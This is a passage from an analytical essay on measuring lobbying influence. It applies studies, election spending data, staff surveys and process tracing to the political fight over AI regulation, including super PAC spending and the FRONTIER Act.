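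In the original study, business had no clear advantage over citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, winning nine of the 16 issues on which it faced such coalitions. It did better against trade unions, winning nine of 11. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues later analyzed the same issues by type of opponent in *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*. They found that when business had no opponents, it got what it wanted 89% of the time after four years, more often than other unopposed groups did. Dür and colleagues found a similar pattern in the EU. Groups may therefore have influence simply by opposing business.

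### Studies that reach different conclusions

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are the scholars most often cited for the view that money rules American politics. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of average citizens, the views of affluent citizens (at the 90th percentile of income), and the positions of 43 powerful lobbies and industries. They combined the lobbies' positions as

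net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of lobbies strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same for those opposed. The logarithm (ln) means that each additional lobby counts for less than the one before.

With all three in one model, affluent citizens and interest groups each had a substantial effect, and average citizens had almost none. A policy change had an estimated 16% chance of adoption when five of the lobbies strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance when the lobbies were strongly in favour.

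Gilens and Page's finding appears to conflict with the 98-issue study, which found no relationship between a side's success and how many of its lobbies were on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful. Gilens and Page drew most of their lobbies from the same list, but they subtracted opponents from supporters, whereas the 98-issue study counted only the listed lobbies on one side. Lobbies from the list opposed each other on 17 of the 98 issues. Gilens and Page also had 18 times as many cases, so they could detect much smaller effects.

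Gilens and Page's results agree with the 98-issue study in other ways. All three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. They also found a strong status-quo bias: even changes that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. They measured positions instead of spending, and their results can't show that lobbying caused anything, because lobbies may support changes that officials already want to make. People who cite the study as proof that billionaires control policy go further than the data, because the study's affluent citizens were ordinary survey respondents with high incomes, not political donors.

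Two studies of different data support the main findings of Baumgartner and colleagues. Amy McKay interviewed no new sample for her 2012 study but analysed existing interviews with 776 Washington lobbyists, and she found little relationship between their organisations' money and their success, although money was linked to certain tactics and traits that did help. In a companion article, she estimated that it took about 3.5 lobbyists for a proposal to offset one against it. Frédéric Varone and colleagues, who followed Californian interest groups through several institutions, also found in 2017 that defending the status quo was an advantage.

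Lowery's 2013 article gives several reasons why researchers so often find no influence, including narrow measures and opponents who cancel each other out. If the AI safety movement's money seems unrelated to its results, its lobbying may have achieved little, or it may have achieved a good deal against opponents who lobbied just as hard.

Some economists do find returns to lobbying, usually by studying financial gains instead of votes. Brian Richter and colleagues showed in 2009 that companies that spent more on lobbying paid lower effective tax rates the following year. Raquel Alexander and colleagues calculated in the same year that companies earned more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits. This often-quoted figure is not a good estimate of influence, because any company with foreign profits could use the tax holiday, even if it had left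 the lobbying to others.

Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy legislation in Congress is more careful and helps reconcile the two kinds of result. She estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a policy was enacted, yet earned an average return of more than 130%. Both can be true when the stakes are high. If a company spends $1 million to raise the chance of a law worth $500 million to it by half a percentage point, it gains $2.5 million on average. But the lobbying will almost certainly not change whether the law passes, and a researcher would need tens of thousands of contests to detect a difference of half a point. A donor who thinks a frontier AI law would prevent a disaster can make the same calculation. The donation may be well worth making even if it has no detectable effect on the record of wins and losses.

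## Money in the fight over AI regulation

AI companies are much richer than the safety movement, but research on lobbying suggests that total spending is a poor guide to who wins. It also suggests that heavy spending by one side will attract spending by the other, and that whoever wants to change the law will usually lose. So far Congress has neither overridden state AI laws, as the companies want, nor passed a frontier AI law, as the advocates want.

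### Lobbying

American law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. Meta reported $5.9 million for July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a quarterly record for each. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so small differences between its figure and theirs mean little. Together with Alphabet and Microsoft, these companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

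These sums pay for much more than the fight over frontier AI. Anthropic's latest filing also lists children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres.

The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of the year, and it lobbied on AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters, which was that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

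Lobbying filings are an even worse guide to the safety movement's resources. Research, fellowships and most public campaigning fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, and tax law limits how much charities may lobby. Some advocates also think the movement has neglected lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit that wanted the government to license the most advanced AI systems, ran out of money and closed in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had argued that funders were paying for too much research and too little direct advocacy.

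Green-Lowe was asking for donations at the time, so he had an interest in that conclusion. But the closure shows that the movement has no common budget, and a rich funder's money helps only the groups that the funder chooses to support. California and New York enacted their frontier laws later the same year, but this is weak evidence about the Center's value because the Center worked mainly on Congress.

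### Two election networks

Both sides also spend money on elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched its network in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First followed some months later to counter it and press for stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit tallied their results shortly after the November election.

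| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through an affiliated nonprofit |
| Reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

By these figures, the side that wants more regulation spent more, but federal filings indicate that it spent less. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million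 on general-election races and Public First another $1.1 million, bringing their direct spending to roughly $35 million and $24 million.

Last-minute advertising cannot explain a gap of nearly $40 million for Public First. Its total probably includes overheads, transfers such as the $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, and advertising about issues instead of candidates, which the nonprofit can often pay for without reporting it to the Federal Election Commission. Federal totals also leave out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

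Transfers between committees can also inflate spending totals, because adding a transfer to what the recipient spent counts the same money twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.98 million by 14 October and paid out $52.16 million, of which $47 million went to other committees.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. According to Sledge, the company stipulated that its money not be spent on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

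Scripps News reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The other $40 million would not cover $63 million of election spending. Either the network raised more later, or the $63 million includes spending on work that Anthropic's condition allows. The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

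Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and describes this as one small group buying policy. But the total combines donations from Anthropic and from the donors Public First was set up to oppose, so it is weak evidence of how far the industry moved policy in any direction.

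### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First's direct spending was closer to $13 million, according to filings. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, which made it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39.1% to 35% with 85% of votes counted, according to HR NEWS.

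Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is doubtful how much it influenced that result. A group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman. Bores said the attacks had raised the profile of AI as an issue. If they helped him present himself as the industry's enemy, Leading the Future's influence on the vote may even have been negative.

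The result also depends on which counterfactual a researcher picks. If Leading the Future had not spent its $8 million and everything else had stayed the same, Bores might have come closer to winning. But Public First exists because Leading the Future does, and it might not have spent $15 million on a candidate who wasn't under attack. Without either network, Bores would have had about $15 million less support and $8 million less opposition, and he could have done worse.

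The effect on policy was probably smaller than the effect on the race, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The movement lost a legislator with unusual expertise in its subject, but the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

After the November election, Public First's co-founder Brad Carson declared "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%. Neither the claim nor the percentages show what difference the money made.

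Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, where nearly any nominee of the right party would have won. The higher-spending House candidate wins more than 90% of the time, according to OpenSecrets research cited by Fortune (2026), but donors tend to give to likely winners.

Data on primaries show the same problem. White's *Election results* combines spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in the primaries for 88 seats. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, because some of the largest sums went into races they lost.

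A national swing then gave Democrats almost every close race, whichever AI network had backed their Republican opponents. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and she lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won. The network that spent more lost both there and in Manhattan, but two results with such different causes can't establish a pattern.

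A better test compares each network's actual wins with the number it could have expected without its spending. As an illustration with invented chances, suppose that a candidate in a safe seat has a 97% chance of winning and every other candidate has a 50% chance. Suppose also that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates and eight of Public First's 17 were in safe seats.

| Network | Expected wins, safe seats | Expected wins, other seats | Total expected | Actual | Difference |
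|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 40 × 0.97 = 38.8 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 42.8 | 41 | −1.8 |
| Public First | 8 × 0.97 = 7.8 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 12.3 | 10 | −2.3 |

Relative to expected wins, the two networks differ by half a seat, despite the gap of 26 percentage points between their win rates, and both did slightly worse than expected. Luck alone would typically move each total by nearly two wins, so these differences mean little. If Leading the Future's eight contested candidates had only a 30% chance of winning, because several were Republicans in a very bad year for the party, the network should have expected 41.2 wins, almost exactly what it got.

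Real influence could easily go undetected amid such random variation. If the money had raised each of the eight contested candidates' chances of winning by five percentage points, Leading the Future's candidates would have won 0.4 more seats on average.

Replacing the invented chances with real ones is difficult. Forecasters' final ratings already include any effect of the advertising, so a researcher who uses them will subtract that effect along with the other factors that influence the result. Earlier ratings avoid this problem but don't account for the swing. Good forecasts are also rare for primaries, where most of the money went.

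Campaign spending is most likely to have real influence in close races with few other large spenders. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, survive a primary in March. NDTV Profit calls her win narrow, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, say she won easily. If it was narrow, the money may have kept her in Congress. She co-chairs the House Democratic commission on AI, whose co-chairs rejected the first draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill. But Public First probably backed her because she already favoured regulation, so she might well have taken the same position without its help.

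### Spending to frighten legislators

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The strategy is to punish a few opponents and reward friends in both parties, so that other politicians avoid provoking the group. If this works, legislators whose races the group never entered also change their behaviour, so a count of races won and lost misses most of the effect.

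*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement from the Leading the Future network praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Both advertisements appeal to voters in the candidate's own party, so a win for either man is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

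Candidates do not always agree with the groups that supported them, either. McAdams now wants "federal guardrails" for AI. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

Fear is harder to observe because its effect would be bills that nobody introduced. The FRONTIER Act appeared only a month after Bores lost, with sponsors from both parties, so the threat did not stop Congress from introducing AI bills. But Obernolte and Trahan had committed to legislation before the primary. A researcher could instead check whether legislators facing a difficult primary became less likely than their colleagues to co-sponsor AI bills after June 2026.

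Some evidence suggests that the strategy provoked more opposition than it deterred. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had launched in June to counter groups like Leading the Future.

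Leading the Future still had $23.8 million in its main account in mid-October and says it will spend in the 2028 campaign. Legislators can fear money that the group hasn't spent yet, but a study of this year's results doesn't count it.

### Who benefits when nothing passes

Because of status-quo bias, how much money helps each side depends on what that side needs from Congress or a state legislature. Inaction helps different sides on different questions.

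| Question | If nothing passes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duties for frontier developers | Developers have no such duties under federal law | Companies that want light regulation |
| Federal override of state AI laws | States keep their laws and can pass more | Advocates of state laws |
| A frontier law in a state without one | Developers face no new duties there | Companies that want light regulation |

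Leading the Future therefore defends the status quo on federal safety duties and wants to change it on preemption. The network describes its goal as a "national regulatory framework", a phrase NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Attempts in Congress to limit those laws failed twice in 2025.

After the election, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation could not pass the Senate without 60 votes. The Democrats will hold 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans even if their own party were united. But the same rule applies to Hunt's side, which would need at least 16 Democrats to override state laws even if every Republican agreed.

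The FRONTIER Act joins the two questions by giving companies relief from some state laws in exchange for federal duties. If the deal fails, safety groups do not win federal audits, and companies stay subject to the rules of California, New York and any other state that adopts similar ones.

Each new state law, even a modest one, makes that outcome less attractive to companies and strengthens the advocates' position in Washington. A company that wants one national rulebook may therefore accept stricter federal duties in 2027 than it would have in 2025. If the bill dies instead, the companies that wanted preemption would lose it but also avoid the audits, so a researcher should not simply record a win for industry. Whether those companies won would depend on whether they feared the audits more than they valued preemption.

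## Attributed influence, or asking participants who mattered

A preference attainment score can't show whether a company feared audits more than it valued preemption, or whether an advocate's phone call changed a legislator's mind. The people involved may know, so researchers who study attributed influence ask them. Respondents then have to judge what would have happened without the advocacy, which is the hardest part of measuring influence.

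### Three kinds of respondent

*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) measures influence by asking organisations active in Swiss energy policy to rate their own influence on that policy, using a six-point scale from "no influence at all" to "very strong influence". A group knows what it did in private, which outsiders don't, but each group rates only itself, so two equally influential groups may give different scores.

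Peers or officials can rate groups instead. Oeri and colleagues also asked each organisation to list the ones it considered influential in energy policy, and counted how many others named each organisation. Every respondent contributes to every score, so one biased answer has little effect. But people are more likely to name a group they have seen in the newspapers than one that works through private meetings.

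Outside experts can also rate groups' influence or estimate the probability of policy outcomes. Animal Ask, which studies lobbying for the animal advocacy movement, reviewed the academic research and advised against using its published estimates to predict what a campaign will achieve. It found only one study that separated the effect of lobbying from the success a policy would have had anyway, and it covered a single issue. Animal Ask suggests looking into expert judgement and panels of "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

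Such a panel could estimate both probabilities in Dahl's formula, that a bill passes with a group's lobbying and that it passes without it. Over many bills, researchers can check the estimates with lobbying against what happened, but they can never check the estimate without lobbying for a bill the group lobbied on. A good record of predicting which bills pass is therefore only indirect evidence that someone can judge influence.

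### Three measures of the same organisations

Oeri and colleagues invited 680 Swiss organisations to answer a survey in 2019 and got usable answers from 312. They also calculated preference attainment from documents by comparing the boxes organisations had ticked in two government consultations with what parliament later passed on 44 items.

The three measures gave different results. Organisations that rated themselves highly tended to have somewhat better reputations, but reputation had no visible relationship with preference attainment. More than half of the organisations got no mentions, while one got 118. A count of mentions can therefore identify the best-known groups but does not measure differences among the rest.

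The measures also gave different results for money. Oeri and colleagues sorted organisations into seven bands by their yearly budget for political work. With each step up, an organisation's rating of itself rose by 0.23 points and its expected number of mentions by more than half. But richer organisations got slightly less of what they wanted. By the model's estimates, a typical non-business organisation got its way on about 68% of items if it was in the lowest band and about 61% if it was in the highest.

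Oeri and colleagues suggest that rich organisations may have shaped the bills before the consultations began. Parliament's later changes could then only lower their scores, whereas survey respondents could take the earlier influence into account. Another possibility is that respondents treat visible signs of money as signs of influence. There is a hint of this in the study, where press and television appearances helped to explain why organisations with larger budgets had better reputations, but seats on official working groups, which outsiders rarely notice, did not. The working groups mattered more clearly for organisations' ratings of themselves.

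Self-ratings and reputations broadly agree, which Oeri and colleagues find reassuring. But organisations may judge themselves and one another by the same misleading signs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Lobbyists who claim success after losing

Lobbyists' ratings of their own success can be compared with what happened to the proposals they worked on. Lyons, McKay and Reifler (2019), in *High-status lobbyists are most likely to overrate their success*, reused interviews with 776 Washington lobbyists that McKay had used to study money. Each lobbyist had picked up to five proposals from a list and said whether their client or organisation achieved all, most, about half, few or none of its objectives. Lyons and colleagues then looked up what had become of each of the 77 proposals.

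| What the lobbyist said the organisation achieved | Its preferred outcome happened | Its preferred outcome did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all objectives | 69% | 32% |
| About half | 14% | 16% |
| Few or none | 17% | 52% |

Some losers' claims of success may be fair. A lobbyist who opposed a bill that passed may still have got its worst clause removed, but this coding counts the result as a defeat. Lyons and colleagues therefore also compared each lobbyist's answer with the average answer from their side of the same issue. By both tests, lobbyists rated their success higher if they earned more, had worked in Congress, lived in the Washington area or handled a wide range of issues.

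Lobbyists for public interest groups, by contrast, were about 11 percentage points less likely than others to say they had met most or all of their goals, after accounting for the actual outcome. But AI safety groups can't assume that their own staff are modest, because a group's director may also be a well-paid former congressional aide who lives in Washington. Together, the traits and activities that Lyons and colleagues measured explained only about 3% of the differences between lobbyists on the same side, far too little to correct any one person's answer.

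A single lobbyist's answer had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual outcome, while the average for a whole side had a correlation of 0.63, because individual errors partly cancel out. But the average gives everyone on a side the same score, so it can't separate the influence of the AI safety movement from that of the privacy groups, unions or companies that wanted the same result. The interview question was also about objectives achieved, so even an honest answer measures success rather than influence.

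### Groups that get their way without lobbying

In *Viral Lobbying*, Crepaz, Junk and colleagues (2022) asked interest groups in seven European countries and at EU level separately about their influence and success during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 1,500 groups responded in 2020 or 2021, with response rates of 22.7% and 14.3%, which are common in this field. Groups rated three things from 0 to 10: their own impact on COVID decisions, how closely COVID policies matched their goals, and whether those policies had taken enough account of their interests, which the researchers call satisfaction.

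Which groups scored higher depended on the question. Groups with at least five lobbying staff rated their impact at 5.1, compared with 2.7 for groups with less than one full-time post. They also reported a closer match with their goals (5.8 against 4.3) but were no more satisfied. The groups that the pandemic hit hardest reported twice as much impact as those it hit least (4.8 against 2.4), but no closer match with their goals, and they were, if anything, slightly less satisfied. A researcher who asked only about impact would conclude that governments had listened to the hardest-hit groups.

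Crepaz and colleagues accept that lobbyists somewhat overestimate their impact, but cite earlier research suggesting that all types of group do so to a similar degree. Lyons and colleagues' results suggest that public interest lobbyists do so less. If so, the gap between business and citizen groups in self-rated impact (4.0 against 3.2 in 2020) is partly a difference in confidence.

The survey reached groups that had hardly lobbied as well as active ones, which makes it possible to study groups that benefit from other people's efforts (Junk and Hanegraaff 2022, *Are active lobbyists more satisfied with policy outcomes than free riders?*). *Structural lobbying power?* (*Policy Studies Journal*, 2026) compares groups at different levels of lobbying in a survey of eight European polities during the pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied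 little. Business groups and groups from economically important sectors reported the same on COVID policy.

The article attributes this to structural power, meaning that governments look after economically important interests without being asked. The evidence is still self-reported, and a large company that does not lobby may belong to a trade association that does. But the finding matters for surveys about AI, because a company that plans to build data centres may affect officials' decisions without contacting them, and a list of contacts would not show this. Safety nonprofits have no comparable investments, so nearly all their influence has to come from things they do.

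### Who gains from which answer

Almost everyone who could answer a survey about the AI safety movement has a reason to slant their answers. Staff have to show funders results, and funders like to think their grants worked. Critics gain from alleging hidden control, as in press claims about funded fellows. Officials may deny that anyone swayed them because they want to seem independent, or they may thank advocates whose support they need for the next vote. The FRONTIER Act co-sponsor who credited advocates for the change to its preemption clause may have been sincere, but he also had a reason to thank them.

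The clearest example of the funding incentive comes from Britain. ControlAI is an advocacy organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. In 2026 lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign in Parliament with eight other British campaigns. They declared that Torchbearer works with ControlAI, that ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer, and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. Their data on ControlAI's campaign came from its own impact report, website and staff.

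By this account, about three full-time advisers started with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The assessment ranks the campaign among the fastest and most efficient it examined, and concludes that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

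The speed depends on which signatories one counts. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The table uses the assessment's figures for four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Signatories per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | about 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
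| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

If only MPs are counted, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two campaigns. This comparison is harsh on ControlAI in some ways, because climate change and the EU were familiar causes when those campaigns began, while only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. The Big Ask's signatures were also on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that is easy for an MP to sign. Even so, the assessment's ranking is less certain than its conclusion suggests.

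A bigger problem is that the signatures do not directly measure influence on policy. Nobody could have signed ControlAI's statement if ControlAI had not written it, so the group's influence on the number of signatures is close to total by construction. ControlAI reports that 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. Leaving out existing supporters was sensible, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who refuse.

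The campaign's most concrete result is an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it in March 2026, but the House had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. Ministers mostly decide what goes into government bills, and the assessment counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies over roughly the same period, compared with about one with ControlAI. It cautions that the figures are not directly comparable because ControlAI mainly approaches backbenchers.

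Someone without ties to ControlAI could have run a short survey asking signatories why they signed and what they thought about AI regulation, then asked similar MPs whom ControlAI had not yet approached the same questions about regulation. If both groups gave the same answers about regulation, the meetings would have recorded opinions the MPs already held.

### Asking experts about the other side

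For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about whether and how industry captures American AI regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information.

These numbers show which routes to influence came to the experts' minds, not how much each route changed policy. A route that 15 people named could have mattered less than one that seven named. The interviews were about capture by industry, so they produced examples of it. Similar interviews about capture by safety groups would probably produce a list too, and the two lists would not reveal which side had more influence. AI policy is also a small field, so some experts in any such sample are likely to have worked with or against the organisations they are judging.

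Interviews of this kind are most useful at the start of a study. If most experts say that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, a researcher who scores only the final text of laws knows that the score leaves out this influence.

### A questionnaire for legislative staff

Legislative staff are usually better witnesses to a group's influence than the group or its critics, because they hear requests from many sides and don't have to raise money based on the answer. The survey below uses the FRONTIER Act as its example. It should go to the staff member responsible for AI in every House office that worked on the bill, and in a random sample of other offices from both parties. The person running it should take no money from AI companies or the AI safety movement, and should promise respondents anonymity.

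| Question | Form of answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which provisions did you work on: outside audits, the power to suspend a model, the size thresholds, or preemption? | Tick all that apply; later questions cover only these | Keeps people from rating a group's general reputation |
| 2. What most affected the wording of this provision? | Open, before any group's name appears | Leaves room for voters, events and colleagues |
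| 3. Who supplied wording or analysis that your office used? | Up to five names from memory | Records help as well as contact |
| 4. Did any of these organisations contact your office about this provision? | Yes, no or not sure, for a list in random order that includes two invented names | Detects false memories and guesses |
| 5. If this organisation had taken no part, would the provision be further from what it wanted, about the same, or closer? | One answer for each "yes" in question 4, or "don't know" | Asks about influence and allows it to be negative |
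| 6. What did this organisation ask for that your office rejected? | Open | Lets staff show independence, so that admitting influence is easier |
| 7. Have you worked for any of these organisations, or held a fellowship that one of them paid for? | Yes or no, at the end | Lets the researcher compare staff with and without ties |

One invented name should sound like a safety nonprofit and the other like a trade association, and the researcher should check that neither exists. If respondents say they remember the fake nonprofit more often than the fake association, they are probably exaggerating the movement's presence. The researcher should tell respondents about the invented names afterwards.

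The invented names also allow a rough correction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40 people answer question 4 about audits. Fourteen of them (35%) report contact with a real safety group, and four (10%) report contact with the fake one. If people who had no contact with the real group wrongly claim it at the same 10% rate, the true share t satisfies

0.35 = t + 0.10 × (1 − t)

so t = 0.25 / 0.90, or about 28%. The correction is probably too small for a well-known group, since people are more likely to imagine contact with a name they have heard. The sample is a larger source of doubt. With 40 answers, an observed 35% is compatible with anything from about 22% to 50%.

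For question 5, "further" scores +1, "about the same" 0 and "closer" −1. The researcher should average the scores separately for offices that supported the bill and offices that opposed it. Staff who opposed the bill might credit a safety group to discredit the text, and staff who supported it might deny any outside help. If both sides rate the group's influence on audits about equally, neither motive is likely to explain the ratings. The researcher should also repeat the calculation without anyone who claimed contact with an invented group.

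The survey should go out within weeks of each new version of the bill, before staff forget or change jobs. Even then, staff can't report influence they don't know about. A safety group may send a clause to one office, which passes it to a second office in a draft that no longer carries the group's name. Staff in the second office could then honestly say that no outside group had helped them.

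## Process tracing within a single decision

Process tracing is detective work on a single decision. For example, a researcher may be able to trace a clause back through earlier drafts to the email where it first appeared, even when the office's staff can't say where it came from. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) teaches the method partly through a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse.

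The researcher first lists every plausible cause of the decision, including mundane ones such as a deadline. They then write down what evidence each cause should have left, before looking at the drafts, votes, emails and interviews. The order matters because almost any document can seem to support a favourite theory if the researcher hasn't decided in advance what would count against it.

### Hoops, smoking guns and Bayes' rule

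Some evidence is mainly useful for ruling out an explanation. If a safety group shaped a clause, it must have been in touch with someone involved before the office wrote the draft. Political scientists call this requirement a hoop test, because a hypothesis has to jump through the hoop to remain plausible. Passing proves little, since many other groups will have been in touch too.

Passing a smoking-gun test can confirm an explanation, but failing one does little to refute it. An example would be an email from the group that contains the clause word for word, sent the day before the office produced its draft. Most influence leaves no such email, so failing to find one weakens the claim of influence only somewhat.

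Collier's scheme, which builds on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, has two more tests. A straw-in-the-wind test slightly changes the odds that an explanation is right, and a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Collier warns against applying the labels rigidly. The political scientist James Mahoney adds that when researchers have considerable doubt about their evidence, hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests.

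Bennett, writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), notes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which gives a rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Let H be the hypothesis that advocates were necessary, meaning that the decision would have gone the other way without them. Let E be a piece of evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × (1 − P(H))]

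Suppose the researcher starts with a belief of 0.3 that the advocates were necessary, and looks for a staff memo that cites their analysis. The researcher thinks the chance of finding such a memo is 0.6 if the advocates were necessary and 0.2 if they weren't. If the memo turns up, the belief rises to

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

If a thorough search finds no memo, the probability of influence falls to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 0.18. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Finding the memo would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 0.25 and a sympathiser's from 0.5 to 0.75, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the advocates had influence.

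A second memo of equal weight from an unconnected office would raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.79, but a newspaper article based on the first memo would add nothing. The table applies the rule to each test, again starting from 0.3. The chances are invented for a typical example of each test.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if advocates were necessary | Chance if they weren't | Belief if the researcher finds it | Belief if not |
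|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

### How the Senate dropped the moratorium

The Senate's removal of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill suits process tracing because many groups claimed or received credit for it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the idea in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz raised it at a hearing in May 2025, and a House committee put it into the budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that opposition picked up only after the House had passed the bill. On 3 June, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican,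 admitted that she hadn't known about the provision when she voted, and threatened to vote against the bill when it came back.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule bars provisions unrelated to the budget from such a bill. Cruz therefore linked the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* dates the first Senate text, which involved $500 million of new broadband money, to 5 June. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, had approved a rewritten version by 26 June, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

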